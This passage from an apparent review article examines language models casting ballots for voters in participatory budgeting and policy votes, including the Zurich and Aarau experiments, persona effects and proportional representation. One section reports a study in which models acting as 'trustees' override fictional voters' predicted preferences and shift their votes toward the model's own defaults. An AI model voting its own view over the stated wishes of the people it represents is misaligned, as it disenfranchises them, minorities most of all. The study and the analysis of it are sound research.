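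| Delegates | Average Jaccard similarity to the student's ballot | Tau with the students' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no persona | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2, persona | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no persona | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, persona | 0.30 | 0.54 |

LLaMA-2 without personas did little better than chance, since two random ballots of five projects have an average similarity of about 0.13. GPT-4's similarity of 0.30 with personas corresponds to sharing slightly more than two of the five projects. Its tau of 0.54 means it agreed with the students on about 77% of pairs, up from about 70% without personas. Asking the models to reason about their preferences before voting made no significant difference.

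People do not reproduce their own ballots perfectly either, so their consistency is a fairer standard than a similarity of 1.0. In the original experiment, Yang and colleagues had the students choose five projects in two formats. About 41% chose the same five both times, and 77% changed at most one. The average similarity between a student's own two ballots was therefore at least 0.65, more than twice what GPT-4 achieved with personas.

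### Short ballots and the order of the list

When students could approve any number of projects, they approved between 2 and all 24, with a median of 10. GPT-4's median was 5, and LLaMA-2's ballots clustered around 7. A delegate that approves five projects for a voter who supports ten leaves out at least half of that voter's approvals.

The guarantee still holds when delegates leave projects off their ballots, as long as enough of them keep the project that a group has in common. With 180 voters and CHF 60,000, the quota is 15 students for a cheap project and 30 for an expensive one. Shorter ballots make it harder for a group to reach these numbers.

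The order and numbering of the projects also affected the models' votes. When Yang and colleagues reversed the list, LLaMA-2's ranking changed so much that tau fell to −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but swapping the projects' ID numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list, and both gave plausible reasons for their votes in every version. The students all saw the projects in one order, so the experiment did not measure how much a reversed list would have changed their votes. AI delegates would normally all read the same list, so its layout could shift many ballots at once.

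### Without personas: drift towards cycling projects

Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport. Six projects received a larger share of its votes than of the students' votes, and all were transport projects. Free bike-fixing workshops received more than five times the students' share. Five projects that students had supported received almost none of GPT-4's votes: two children's events, a plant festival, a plan to turn city spaces under trees into gardens, and a wetland for outdoor learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model relied too heavily on the label "university student" and a stereotype of what students want. LLaMA-2 favoured different projects by default, and gave one of those children's events almost eleven times the students' share.

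This is the one-sided drift described in the previous section. If 15 students had all chosen the plant festival, GPT-4's ballots would show none of their support for it. That alone would not violate JR, because each student had also chosen four other projects, and one of those might have won. But the students would have lost any claim to representation based on their shared support for the festival.

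### With personas: ballots that follow the description too closely

Personas reduced the transport bias but made GPT-4 favour each student's own district and favourite category more than the students themselves did. The students gave nearly half of their votes to their own district and nearly half to their favourite category, compared with 25% and 33% for a random ballot. One GPT-4 delegate, for a student from the West district with a strong preference for culture, chose five projects that were all in West, only two of them cultural. The ballot that Yang and colleagues present as typical of the students contained projects from three districts and all three categories.

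Yang and colleagues think the students also considered what would benefit other people. The personas may also have contributed to the error, since they left out the students' weaker interests. Either way, the error resembles the stereotyping within a district described in the previous section. It favours projects with local support over those whose supporters live all over the city. Suppose 30 students, spread evenly over the four districts, want the multicultural festival in the Ost district, which costs CHF 10,000, and that 30 is exactly enough to meet the quota. If only the delegates of Ost students vote for it, just seven or eight ballots support it.

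*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) proposes that an AI respondent should be about as predictable from its persona as a real person who fits the same description. GPT-4's delegates were too predictable. Adding detail to the persona does not always solve this. In the election study by Qi and colleagues, removing education from the voter profiles cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64% without lowering its accuracy.

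Personas can also fail in the opposite way, by understating differences between people. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often gave similar answers for demographic groups that strongly disagree. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found both too little difference between individuals and too much stereotyping in models built from rich data about real people. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those people's own answers. The paper also cites a more encouraging study, in which models based on two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own earlier answers did.

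### Why temperature does not bring minorities back

If delegates' ballots are too similar, an obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A model gives each possible next word a score z and chooses that word with probability proportional to exp(z/t), where t is the temperature. A higher t makes the probabilities more equal.

Yang and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the Jaccard similarity, averaged over pairs of ballots. For GPT-4 without personas, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased diversity from 0.44 to 0.67, while tau fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. They suggest that 1.5 balances the two, but conclude that no setting kept the ballots both diverse and human-like.

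For a minority, however, it matters whose ballots change. In the earlier example, 75 voters want the A projects and 25 want D. If a model without personas casts the A ballot with a probability of 90% and the D ballot with 10%, then at a temperature of 1.5 the odds fall from 9:1 to 9^(1/1.5):1, or about 4.3:1, and the probability of a D ballot rises to 19%. On average, 19 delegates now vote for D, but only about five of them represent people who want it. At a temperature of 2.0, the average is 25, which matches the number of D's supporters only by coincidence, since it would be the same if nobody wanted D.

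A persona adds information about the voter, while a higher temperature only adds noise. If the choices were pure noise, with each delegate picking five of the 24 Zurich projects at random, diversity would be about 0.87, and every project would get 37.5 votes on average, however many students supported it.

Several later papers support this view. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's answers barely varied at any temperature from 0 to 2, because it gave nearly all the probability to one answer. The paper describes the variation between runs as noise around a single judgment, unlike the real differences between people. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found that three models reproduced the correlations between people's scores on different questionnaires less well as the temperature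 rose above the models' defaults. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that a higher temperature also tends to pull the average answer on rating scales towards the middle.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), however, repeated an operations management experiment with language models and found that higher temperatures brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one. That is useful for simulating a population, where it does not matter which simulated person gives which answer, but a delegate has to give the answer of one particular person.

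### Vote totals and proportionality

Yang and colleagues ranked the projects by total votes. They did not work out which projects each set of ballots would fund, or test any axiom of proportionality, so their results do not show whether any group of students would have lost its representation under GPT-4's ballots. Vote totals alone are not enough to determine this. Suppose a losing project costs CHF 5,000 and has 15 supporters. JR fails if none of the 15 supports a winning project and holds for that group if at least one does, but the project's total is 15 either way.

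The ballots are public, so anyone could work out which projects the delegates' ballots would fund and check whether that outcome satisfies JR when judged by the students' own ballots. The Aarau study, covered in the next section, did run AI ballots through different voting rules.

*CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a partial replication, shows how misleading vote totals can be. It used the same students' five-project ballots with Gemma 3-12B, a fairly small Google model. A fifth of the ballots were kept for testing, giving 180 votes from 36 students, an average of 7.5 per project. Gemma's totals were off by an average of 11.9 votes per project without personas and 10.0 with them, compared with 5.0 for random ballots.

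Assuming that the simulated electorate also cast 180 votes, an error of 11.9 means that 143 of those votes would have to move to other projects to match the students' totals. The error would be about the same if all 36 delegates chose the same five projects. Random ballots had a lower error because the students' votes were widely spread, but such ballots do not represent any student. Lin and colleagues reduced the error to 4.0 by combining Gemma's answers with a second model trained on the remaining ballots. But their system simulates a population, so accurate totals do not mean that it would vote correctly for a given student.

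### Later budgeting tests

*LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) also tested whether newer models could infer budgeting preferences without any votes. It used 24 online budgeting elections with about 75 voters each and three open models, two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen2.5. Each model chose projects for the whole group. On average, the models' choices achieved 67% of the total utility that a simple greedy algorithm achieves when they received every vote, 68% when they received only each voter's age, sex and education, and 70% when they received a written description of the votes.

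Damle and Faltings conclude that the models can infer a community's preferences from demographic data. The models may instead have made poor use of the votes when they had them. Qwen2.5's best result was 90% with the votes and 82% without, so a model that handled the votes well did benefit from them. The projects that the models expected to be popular overlapped with the actual favourites by 49% to 73%. If both lists contained three quarters of the projects, as the description of the measure suggests, random lists would overlap by about 75%. Total utility is also a majoritarian score, so a set of projects can score 100% while leaving a minority with nothing.

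The choice of model can also change which option wins. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) simulated referendums on transport policy with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In one scenario, Claude's votes were about 50% more dispersed, as measured by entropy, and in another the two models elected entirely different policies. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 to predict each project's vote total in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw, rather than individual ballots. Even perfect predictions of these totals would not show which voters form a cohesive group.

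Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) measured proportionality in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, but they used language models to write voting rules, not to cast ballots. They scored outcomes in more than 600 real elections by how close they came to Strong-EJR, a version of EJR that protects every member of a cohesive group. In some elections, no outcome can satisfy it. They also proved that, for each set of projects, it is enough to check the largest group of voters who approve all of them. With 24 projects, there are about 16.8 million sets, few enough for a computer to test the Zurich ballots in the same way.

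## The Aarau study: AI ballots under proportional and popularity-based rules

The Zurich experiment compared ballots and vote totals but did not show which projects would have won. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compares the winners that AI ballots and people's own ballots produced for a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau. It uses two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule, and the popularity-based greedy rule. The winners changed less under the proportional rules, and the paper concludes that fair voting rules are resilient to language models' errors. The journal version (2026) reaches the same conclusion with six language models instead of three. Whether this resilience protects minorities depends on why the outcomes were stable.

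### The vote in Aarau

In 2023, Aarau let the public decide how to spend CHF 50,000. People proposed 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects, and the city chose the winners using the method of equal shares, raising voters' shares to use up leftover money. About 1,700 people voted, far fewer than the city's goal of 5,000, according to *Stadtidee*, the city's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025).

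*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded only seven. Those seven would have included "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, which cost 40% of the budget and lost under equal shares. About 34% of voters gave it points. If any points count as approval, that is below the project's quota of 40%, so justified representation (JR) did not entitle its supporters to it. A public herb garden that cost CHF 800, and so had a quota of only 28 of the 1,703 voters, won under equal shares.

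The winning projects came from every district, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, whereas the greedy rule would have funded only city-wide projects and projects in the central district. In surveys by Pournaras and colleagues, the percentage of voters who preferred equal shares to the greedy rule rose from 54% before the vote to 80% afterwards.

### Personas, models and 363 elections

Majumdar and colleagues built personas for 505 Aarau voters who had also answered a survey before the vote. The survey covered age, education, family background and political views, as well as which of nine kinds of project people supported, which groups they wanted projects to benefit, and what they expected of a fair outcome. The researchers listed the projects and their costs in the prompt and asked which ones a person with this profile would prefer. Leaving out project preferences reduced consistency the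 most, by 18.1% in the preprint, compared with 3.5% for political interests.

The study also used two simpler votes. In the first, a survey, 3,314 people chose among five hypothetical projects, ranging from litter bins for CHF 5,000 to bike lanes for CHF 40,000, again with a budget of CHF 50,000. The second used 17,010 people's answers to surveys on the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and the models chose between two candidates.

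The preprint tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, and the journal version added GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. For comparison, a conventional neural network predicted votes from the same personal traits. It beat the preprint's language models by 3.3% on individual ballots and 4.2% on collective outcomes, but GPT-4o mini roughly matched it. All six language models are much weaker than those of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with current models.

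The journal abstract describes "363 real-world voting elections", up from 306 in the preprint because of the newer models. Each is a combination of model, persona, ballot format and voting rule, applied to one of only five sets of human votes: the Aarau vote, the survey vote and the three US elections. The US elections each had a single winner, so all the evidence on proportional rules comes from one town, Aarau.

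### How consistency works

The study takes every pair of projects in which a person's ballot favours one over the other, and measures agreement as the share of those pairs in which the AI ballot favours the same one. A voter who approves five of 33 projects has 5 × 28 = 140 such pairs. If the delegate approves three of those five and two others, its ballot matches the voter's on 3 × 26 = 78 pairs, or 56%. For collective outcomes, each winner counts as preferred to each loser.

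| Agreement between AI and human choices | Preprint (April 2025) | Journal version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ballots, Aarau vote (33 projects) | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| Individual ballots, survey vote (5 projects) | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| Individual votes, US elections (2 candidates) | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| Winners under proportional rules | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| Lead of proportional rules over the greedy rule | 30.7% | 31.6% |
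| Lead with equal numbers of winners | 21.4% | 22.8% |

The scores for individual budget ballots are very low. A delegate that picked three of the 33 projects at random would reproduce about 8.5% of its voter's preferences (3/33 × 30/32), and one that picked five would reproduce 13%. On the five-project ballot, two random approvals would score 30%. By this measure, the AI ballots were no better than chance, although very short ballots or a stricter way of counting could also explain the low scores. The US result is much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

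A collective score of 70% means that the human and AI ballots share about 14 winners if each produces 17. The lead of 31.6% puts the greedy rule at about 38% if it is in percentage points, or 53% if it is relative. With seven winners each, those scores correspond to three or four shared winners.

Part of this gap arises because larger sets of winners overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 17 projects out of 33 share about nine, roughly half, whereas two random sets of seven share one or two. Majumdar and colleagues therefore also compared equal numbers of winners, which reduced the lead to 22.8%.

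### Cheap projects and stable outcomes

The same number of winning projects can differ in cost, which may explain much of the remaining difference between the rules. Under equal shares, a cheap project needs few supporters, so it can lose many ballots, or gain mistaken ones, and still win. Majumdar and colleagues also offer this explanation, as they expect low- and middle-cost projects to be a source of consistency.

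The Aarau results fit this explanation closely. The final report by Odermatt and colleagues lists 17 winners, and the study's supplement gives costs for 32 of the 33 projects. Of the 19 projects that cost CHF 4,000 or less, 15 won, compared with two of the 13 more expensive ones.

If the city had ignored the ballots and funded the cheapest projects first, it would have funded 19 projects for CHF 47,000, including 15 of the 17 real winners. This outcome scores about 65% on the study's measure (15 × 11 matching pairs out of 17 × 15), close to the 69.9% that AI ballots achieved. The comparison is rough because the 69.9% is an average over several tests, but it shows that a high score does not require any information about voters.

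When Majumdar and colleagues removed 80% of the human voters at random and did not replace them with AI ballots, equal shares still selected about 83% of the original winners, or about 14 out of 17. A fifth of the real ballots therefore reproduced the outcome roughly as well as a full set of AI ballots.

According to the study, the rules' stability should be compared with caution because equal shares funds so many more projects. In tests of random abstention that equalised the number of winners, equal shares was still more robust, but "to a much lower extent". The study defends Aarau as a test case on the grounds that people there knew about equal shares when they proposed their projects, whereas most earlier research applied the rule to elections designed for the greedy rule. This makes the test more realistic for cities that adopt equal shares, but it also made the projects cheaper. On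 average, a proposed project in Aarau cost 14% of the budget, a share 48% lower than in 345 earlier elections that Pournaras and colleagues examined.

Evidence from other elections is mixed. In the noise experiments by Boehmer and colleagues, equal shares was the least stable rule. In 24 of their 460 elections, 1% noise made its outcome more likely than not to change. They explain that an extra approval can alter how supporters split a project's cost, which affects what those voters can afford later.

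These findings are compatible with Aarau's because the two studies measure different things. Boehmer and colleagues count any change in the set of winners, which is more likely when the list of winners is long. The consistency score instead stays high when most projects on a long list remain the same. Boehmer and colleagues also found that, except under the greedy rule, the projects that still won after noise was added made up a smaller share of the money than of the winning projects, which suggests that noise displaces expensive projects more easily.

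*Participatory Budgeting* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring the share of money that goes to the same projects. It converted real score ballots into approval ballots and found that outcomes changed much less under equal shares than under the greedy rule. Since cheap projects count for little in this measure, the result is better evidence of resilience than the number of winning projects that stayed the same. However, the study tested a change of ballot format, in which the same voters expressed the same preferences less precisely, rather than a delegate's mistakes about what voters want.

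The bias towards cheap projects may also depend on which version of equal shares is used. Fairstein and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in their experiments, suspect it arises when the rule treats every approved project as equally valuable, whatever its cost. If the rule instead assigns more value to projects that cost more, expensive projects have a better chance of winning, but the outcome may lose some of the stability that cheap winners provide.

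### Shared winners and justified representation

A minority could lose its representation even if AI ballots left most of the winners unchanged. If AI ballots replace one of 17 winners with another project, the consistency score is still 88%. If the lost project is the herb garden, and 28 of its supporters approved no other winner, those 28 people have a claim to representation under JR but no winning project that they approved. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether any of the outcomes satisfied JR or EJR on the human ballots.

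A low consistency score can be equally misleading. In the earlier example, one mistaken approval replaced both winners under Phragmén's rule, so consistency would be zero even though nobody lost any representation.

The guarantee for delegates' ballots is also of little use here, because it requires a quota of accurate delegates. For the 505 voters with personas, the quota is about one voter per CHF 100 of a project's cost, or nine voters for the herb garden and 41 for a CHF 4,000 project. The individual AI ballots are so inaccurate that a group just above its quota would probably have too few accurate delegates. The outcome might still satisfy JR with respect to the human ballots, but that would depend on which projects won.

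Homogenization can make AI ballots look more reliable. The study compared each model's choices for the same voter across ballot formats. Llama3-8B was the most consistent language model, at 76%, compared with 97% for people. Majumdar and colleagues attribute its lead over the other models to ballots that were "not very diverse" and drew on a limited set of projects. If delegates keep choosing the same few projects, the winners will be stable, but the ballots will leave out the preferences of voters who support other projects.

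The study's data are public, so other researchers could check whether the outcomes satisfy JR on the human ballots. The outcomes might satisfy it easily, because each voter had to support at least three projects and more than half of the projects won. Testing for EJR, or counting the voters who supported no winning project, would therefore be more informative.

### AI ballots for people who might not vote

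Majumdar and colleagues also examined whether AI ballots could repair the effects of low turnout. They studied 252 Aarau voters who had answered surveys before and after the vote, and used the answers to identify three groups as likely to abstain: 115 people with low digital literacy, 126 with low engagement and 106 with low trust. They measured engagement by, for example, how often people interacted with other residents, and trust by how satisfied people were with the result of the vote. The low-trust group may therefore simply contain many people whose projects lost.

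The experiment removed between a quarter and all of a group's human ballots, recalculated the winners, and then added AI ballots for some or all of the missing voters. Recovery is the share of the lost consistency with the full human outcome that the AI ballots restore. It equals (c₂ − c₁)/(1 − c₁), where c₁ is the consistency after the removal and c₂ is the consistency after the AI ballots are added. For example, if abstention reduces consistency to 80% and AI ballots raise it to 90%, the recovery is 50%. As a control, the experiment repeated the procedure with random groups of equal size.

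Under equal shares, AI ballots for low-engagement voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost consistency than AI ballots for random voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with low digital literacy and 25% for people with low trust. Averaged over the three groups, recovery was 7.5% higher under the proportional rules than under the greedy rule.

Majumdar and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of abstention does to the outcome. People with similar traits may share tastes, so when they stay away, their projects lose support and drop out, and AI ballots can bring those projects back. Random abstention affects all projects about equally and mostly adds noise. With Llama3-8B, for example, AI ballots restored a street festival called the Long Table in all three groups. The supplement counts the corrections under equal shares:

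| Group | Lost winners restored | Wrong winners removed | Restored, random groups | Removed, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low digital literacy | 1 | 2 | 1.81 | 2.49 |
| Low engagement | 2 | 0 | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| Low trust | 3 | 0 | 2.04 | 2.74 |

For low engagement and low trust, all the corrections were restored winners, as the explanation predicts. But the numbers are tiny. The paper also claims that AI ballots corrected 0.71 more projects for the three groups than for random voters, but it gets this figure by adding the two kinds of correction for the three groups and averaging them for the random ones. If the two kinds are added for all groups, the random groups had more corrections (4.3 against 3 for digital literacy, 2.7 against 2 for engagement, and 4.8 against 3 for trust). The recovery percentages are calculated separately, so AI ballots may still have repaired a larger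 share of the damage in the three groups.

In the survey vote, the winners under equal shares stayed the same when the likely abstainers were absent, so AI ballots had no change to reverse. The greedy rule's outcome did change, and AI ballots helped to restore it. A breakdown by district also favours equal shares, under which AI ballots for a district's likely abstainers did better than those for random voters in 15 of 17 districts, compared with only ten under the greedy rule. This breakdown measures how well the town-wide outcome recovered, not whether residents of each district got projects they wanted.

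Everyone in the experiment had voted, which was necessary for checking the AI ballots against real ones but limits what the experiment can show about real abstainers. The three groups are also very broad, since the study's reported overlaps imply that 251 of the 252 people belonged to at least one. In the Aarau voting data, 78% of participants were on the political left and two thirds had one of the two highest levels of education, so the results may not hold for less educated or right-leaning residents who do not vote.

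Majumdar and colleagues propose AI ballots for people who intend to vote but face barriers, not for those who deliberately abstain. They want the delegates to help these people return to voting, so that the delegates are no longer needed. Pournaras and colleagues asked 296 non-voters in Aarau why they had not voted. The most common reasons were a lack of time (17.1%) and forgetting (12.8%), while 7.7% said the projects did not appeal to them. A delegate could have voted on behalf of all these people, but those who found the projects unappealing may not have wanted it to.

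## Predicted votes on national policies in Brazil and the United States

The Zurich voters were all students and the Aarau voters all lived in one town, so those experiments reveal little about which parts of a country's population AI delegates would represent badly. Studies of national policy cover a wider range of political views, and several compare a model's accuracy between groups. In most of these comparisons, the models are less accurate for conservatives, whose views tend to be further from the models' defaults.

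### Brazil: better predictions for liberals and graduates

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses data from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed visitors pairs of policy proposals, mostly from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right, and asked which they preferred. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals, or about 33 per person.

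The researchers fine-tuned six language models, adjusting their parameters using the choices of half the participants. Each example gave a participant's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, the two proposals, and the participant's choice. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same traits. They saw none of those people's own choices, so a delegate of this kind would predict the same vote on a given pair of proposals for any two people with identical traits.

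LLaMA-2 7B predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B each predicted about 70% correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the models had chosen whichever proposal came first.

Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved left-wing participants who chose one of Bolsonaro's proposals, for whom some models did worse than the rule. The bundle rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time in those cases.

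All six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and college graduates' choices better than those of other participants. Differences in accuracy between men and women varied by model. Liberals outnumbered conservatives in the data, but the political gap remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers of each. The models' original training text may contain more writing by liberals and graduates. Liberals in this sample may also have agreed with each other more, which would make their choices easier to predict from their political label. The study does not distinguish between these explanations, and its accuracy figures do not show which proposals the errors favored.

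### Switzerland: agents for members of parliament

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the Brazilian study, found a similar political gap in Switzerland. Gudiño-Rosero built AI agents for 138 members of parliament from their speeches and votes between 2003 and 2023. To check the agents, Gudiño-Rosero had them rate how well their parties' press releases on later policies represented them. These ratings were then compared with ratings based on what the same politicians had said about those policies in parliament. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens, but only 0.25 for the centrist party Die Mitte and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

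The thesis suggests that conservative attitudes may be more varied, or that right-leaning politicians more often describe a situation than demand a particular action, which makes their positions harder to extract. It also does not rule out an imbalance in the models' original training data.

The agents mainly helped a mediator model write a statement of their party's position. The thesis measures how many of a party's internal factions each statement covers. A statement covers a faction if the faction's agents give it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. Every faction counts equally, whatever its size, so the measure has no quota, unlike JR. The statements covered more factions than the party's own press release on 10 of 12 policies for the Social Democrats, 9 of 10 for the liberal FDP and 7 of 11 for the Swiss People's Party.

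However, the agents also judged these statements. When the ratings came from the politicians' speeches instead, the FDP's result fell to 3 of 7 policies, while the Social Democrats' stayed high at 7 of 9. An agent that misunderstands a politician can approve a statement that the politician would reject.

### Accurate averages and lost minorities

Gudiño and colleagues also tested whether the models could help estimate the preferences of all 267 Brazilian participants from a small sample. They scored each proposal by its win rate, Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ), where wᵢⱼ is the number of times people chose proposal i over proposal j. They compared the win rates in the sample with those among all participants using R², which is 100% when the two sets of win rates are perfectly correlated.

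A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of roughly 30%. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised it to about 75%. The gain was large because, with only 13 people, each proposal appeared in about 13 pairs, which made its win rate very noisy. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

As with the Zurich vote totals, a minority can lose its representation even when the estimate of every proposal's popularity is correct. In the earlier budget example, 75 voters want projects A1 to A5 and 25 want only D. Suppose the delegates' predictions reflect how popular each project is but not which preferences go together. Each delegate approves each A project with 75% probability and D with 25% probability, deciding on each project separately. On average, each A project still gets 75 approvals and D gets 25, as on the true ballots.

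But a delegate that approves D now also approves 3.75 of the A projects on average. Under equal shares, the first four A projects use up 40,000 of the 50,000, and D's supporters hold only about 2,500 of the remaining 10,000. D costs 10,000, so it loses, and the leftover money pays for A5. The 25 people who want only D get nothing, although the delegates' ballots contain the right number of approvals for every project.

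Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found a similar problem in survey simulations. Six models answered 100 questions from each of two US surveys while playing people with given demographic traits. For each real respondent, the researchers measured the distance to the most similar simulated one. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances, which focuses on the people the simulation covers worst, by the equivalent distance between real respondents. A score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another sample of real people would.

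The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A method that drew each answer separately from the real distribution, much like the delegates in the example, scored 1.16 and 1.25, but it had the advantage of access to the real answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match the real distribution for every question, the scores improved only to between 1.13 and 1.23. Some models stayed close to typical combinations of answers, so people with unusual combinations had no close match.

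### Copying a voter's views or judging their interests

The studies so far test whether a model can predict what people would choose, but some voters might prefer a representative who looks after their interests, even against their stated views. Political theorists call a representative who votes as constituents would a *delegate*, and one who relies on their own judgement a *trustee*. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) turned these two roles into instructions for language models. Under either instruction, the model votes on behalf of one person, so both produce AI delegates in the wider sense.

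GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on behalf of each person on ten contested policies and on five where experts largely agree, such as vaccination requirements for schools. Under the delegate instruction, the model predicted how the person would vote. Under the trustee instruction, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for the person in the short and long term. To find each model's default, the researchers gave it no biography and asked whether each policy would benefit society.

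A formula turned the trustee scores into a vote. Each option's value is (1 − w) × its short-term score + w × its long-term score, where w is the weight on the long term, between 0 and 1. The trustee votes for the option with the higher value. Another version used scores for six five-year periods. Maria, one of the fictional voters, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. The value of a yes vote is therefore 55 + 15w and the value of a no vote is 75 − 25w, so the trustee votes yes when w exceeds 0.5. Under the delegate instruction, Claude voted no for Maria because of her party and business background.

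The trustee instruction, with most of the weight on the long term, moved votes on contested policies towards the default in all four models. The share of votes that matched the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. The table shows the two larger models' results for each policy.

| Votes matching the model default, delegate → trustee | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
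|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 63% → 96% | 65% → 100% |
| Pension for everyone over 65 | 66% → 98% | 67% → 100% |
| Housing for homeless people | 59% → 80% | 64% → 100% |
| More immigration | 59% → 77% | 66% → 98% |
| Eating less meat | 54% → 82% | 69% → 100% |
| Mandatory sex education | 63% → 72% | 73% → 100% |
| Stricter abortion rules (both defaults: no) | 52% → 68% | 51% → 66% |
| Longer sentences for violent crime (both defaults: no) | 60% → 79% | 59% → 54% |
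| Higher minimum wage (Sonnet's default: no) | 36% → 28% | 65% → 95% |
| Race and gender as factors in hiring (Sonnet's default: no) | 70% → 60% | 63% → 89% |

GPT-4o predicted that about 35 of the 100 people would vote no on universal healthcare, but as a trustee it voted yes for all 100. In a budget vote with a quota of 20, a group of 35 could lose up to 15 delegates to drift and still keep its claim, but this group would have lost all 35.

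The last two rows of the table suggest that something besides the default also influenced the votes. Claude Sonnet opposed both policies by default and GPT-4o supported both, yet the trustee instruction increased support for them in both models. Sonnet's votes for a higher minimum wage, for example, rose from 64% to 72%. The trustee question may increase support for policies that offer a visible benefit to the individual, regardless of how the model assesses their effect on society.

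Some of the shifts may also come from a tendency to answer yes. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise the minimum wage in 99% of cases, but also voted to keep or lower it in 61%. The averages for each model partly correct for this by including an opposite wording of every policy, but the table does not make this correction.

The movement towards the default came mainly from Republicans and people on low incomes:

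| Votes matching the default on contested policies | Delegate instruction | Trustee instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Under the delegate instruction, 81% of Republicans' votes went against the default. Under the trustee instruction, only 38% did, a drop of more than half. On the policies where experts agree, Republicans' support for the experts' position rose from 68% to 87%. Some voters might welcome that increase, but they would also get the shift toward the default, because the same instruction produced both.

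Fulay and colleagues point out that because the voters are fictional, nobody can check whether the delegate votes were accurate or whether the trustee votes served anyone's interests. The 92% for Democrats and 19% for Republicans may reflect party stereotypes.

### How much a delegate needs to know

Tests on real people show how much personal information a model needs to improve on the default. A digital twin is a model given extensive data about one person so that it can answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* compared people with twins built from their answers to more than 500 questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. It measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale still scored 0.83.

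The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Models that knew only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, the default models, which knew nothing about the person, scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The default was almost as accurate as the twins, even though it gave everyone much the same answer. The correlation between people's answers and the models' answers shows the differences more clearly, because giving everyone the same answer cannot raise it. That correlation was 0.20 for the twins, about 0.15 with demographic facts alone, and 0.08 for the default.

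Results were better in Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. This paper updates the interview study mentioned in the Zurich section and now uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys. The model then predicted their answers to questions that were not in its data. These questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

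| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

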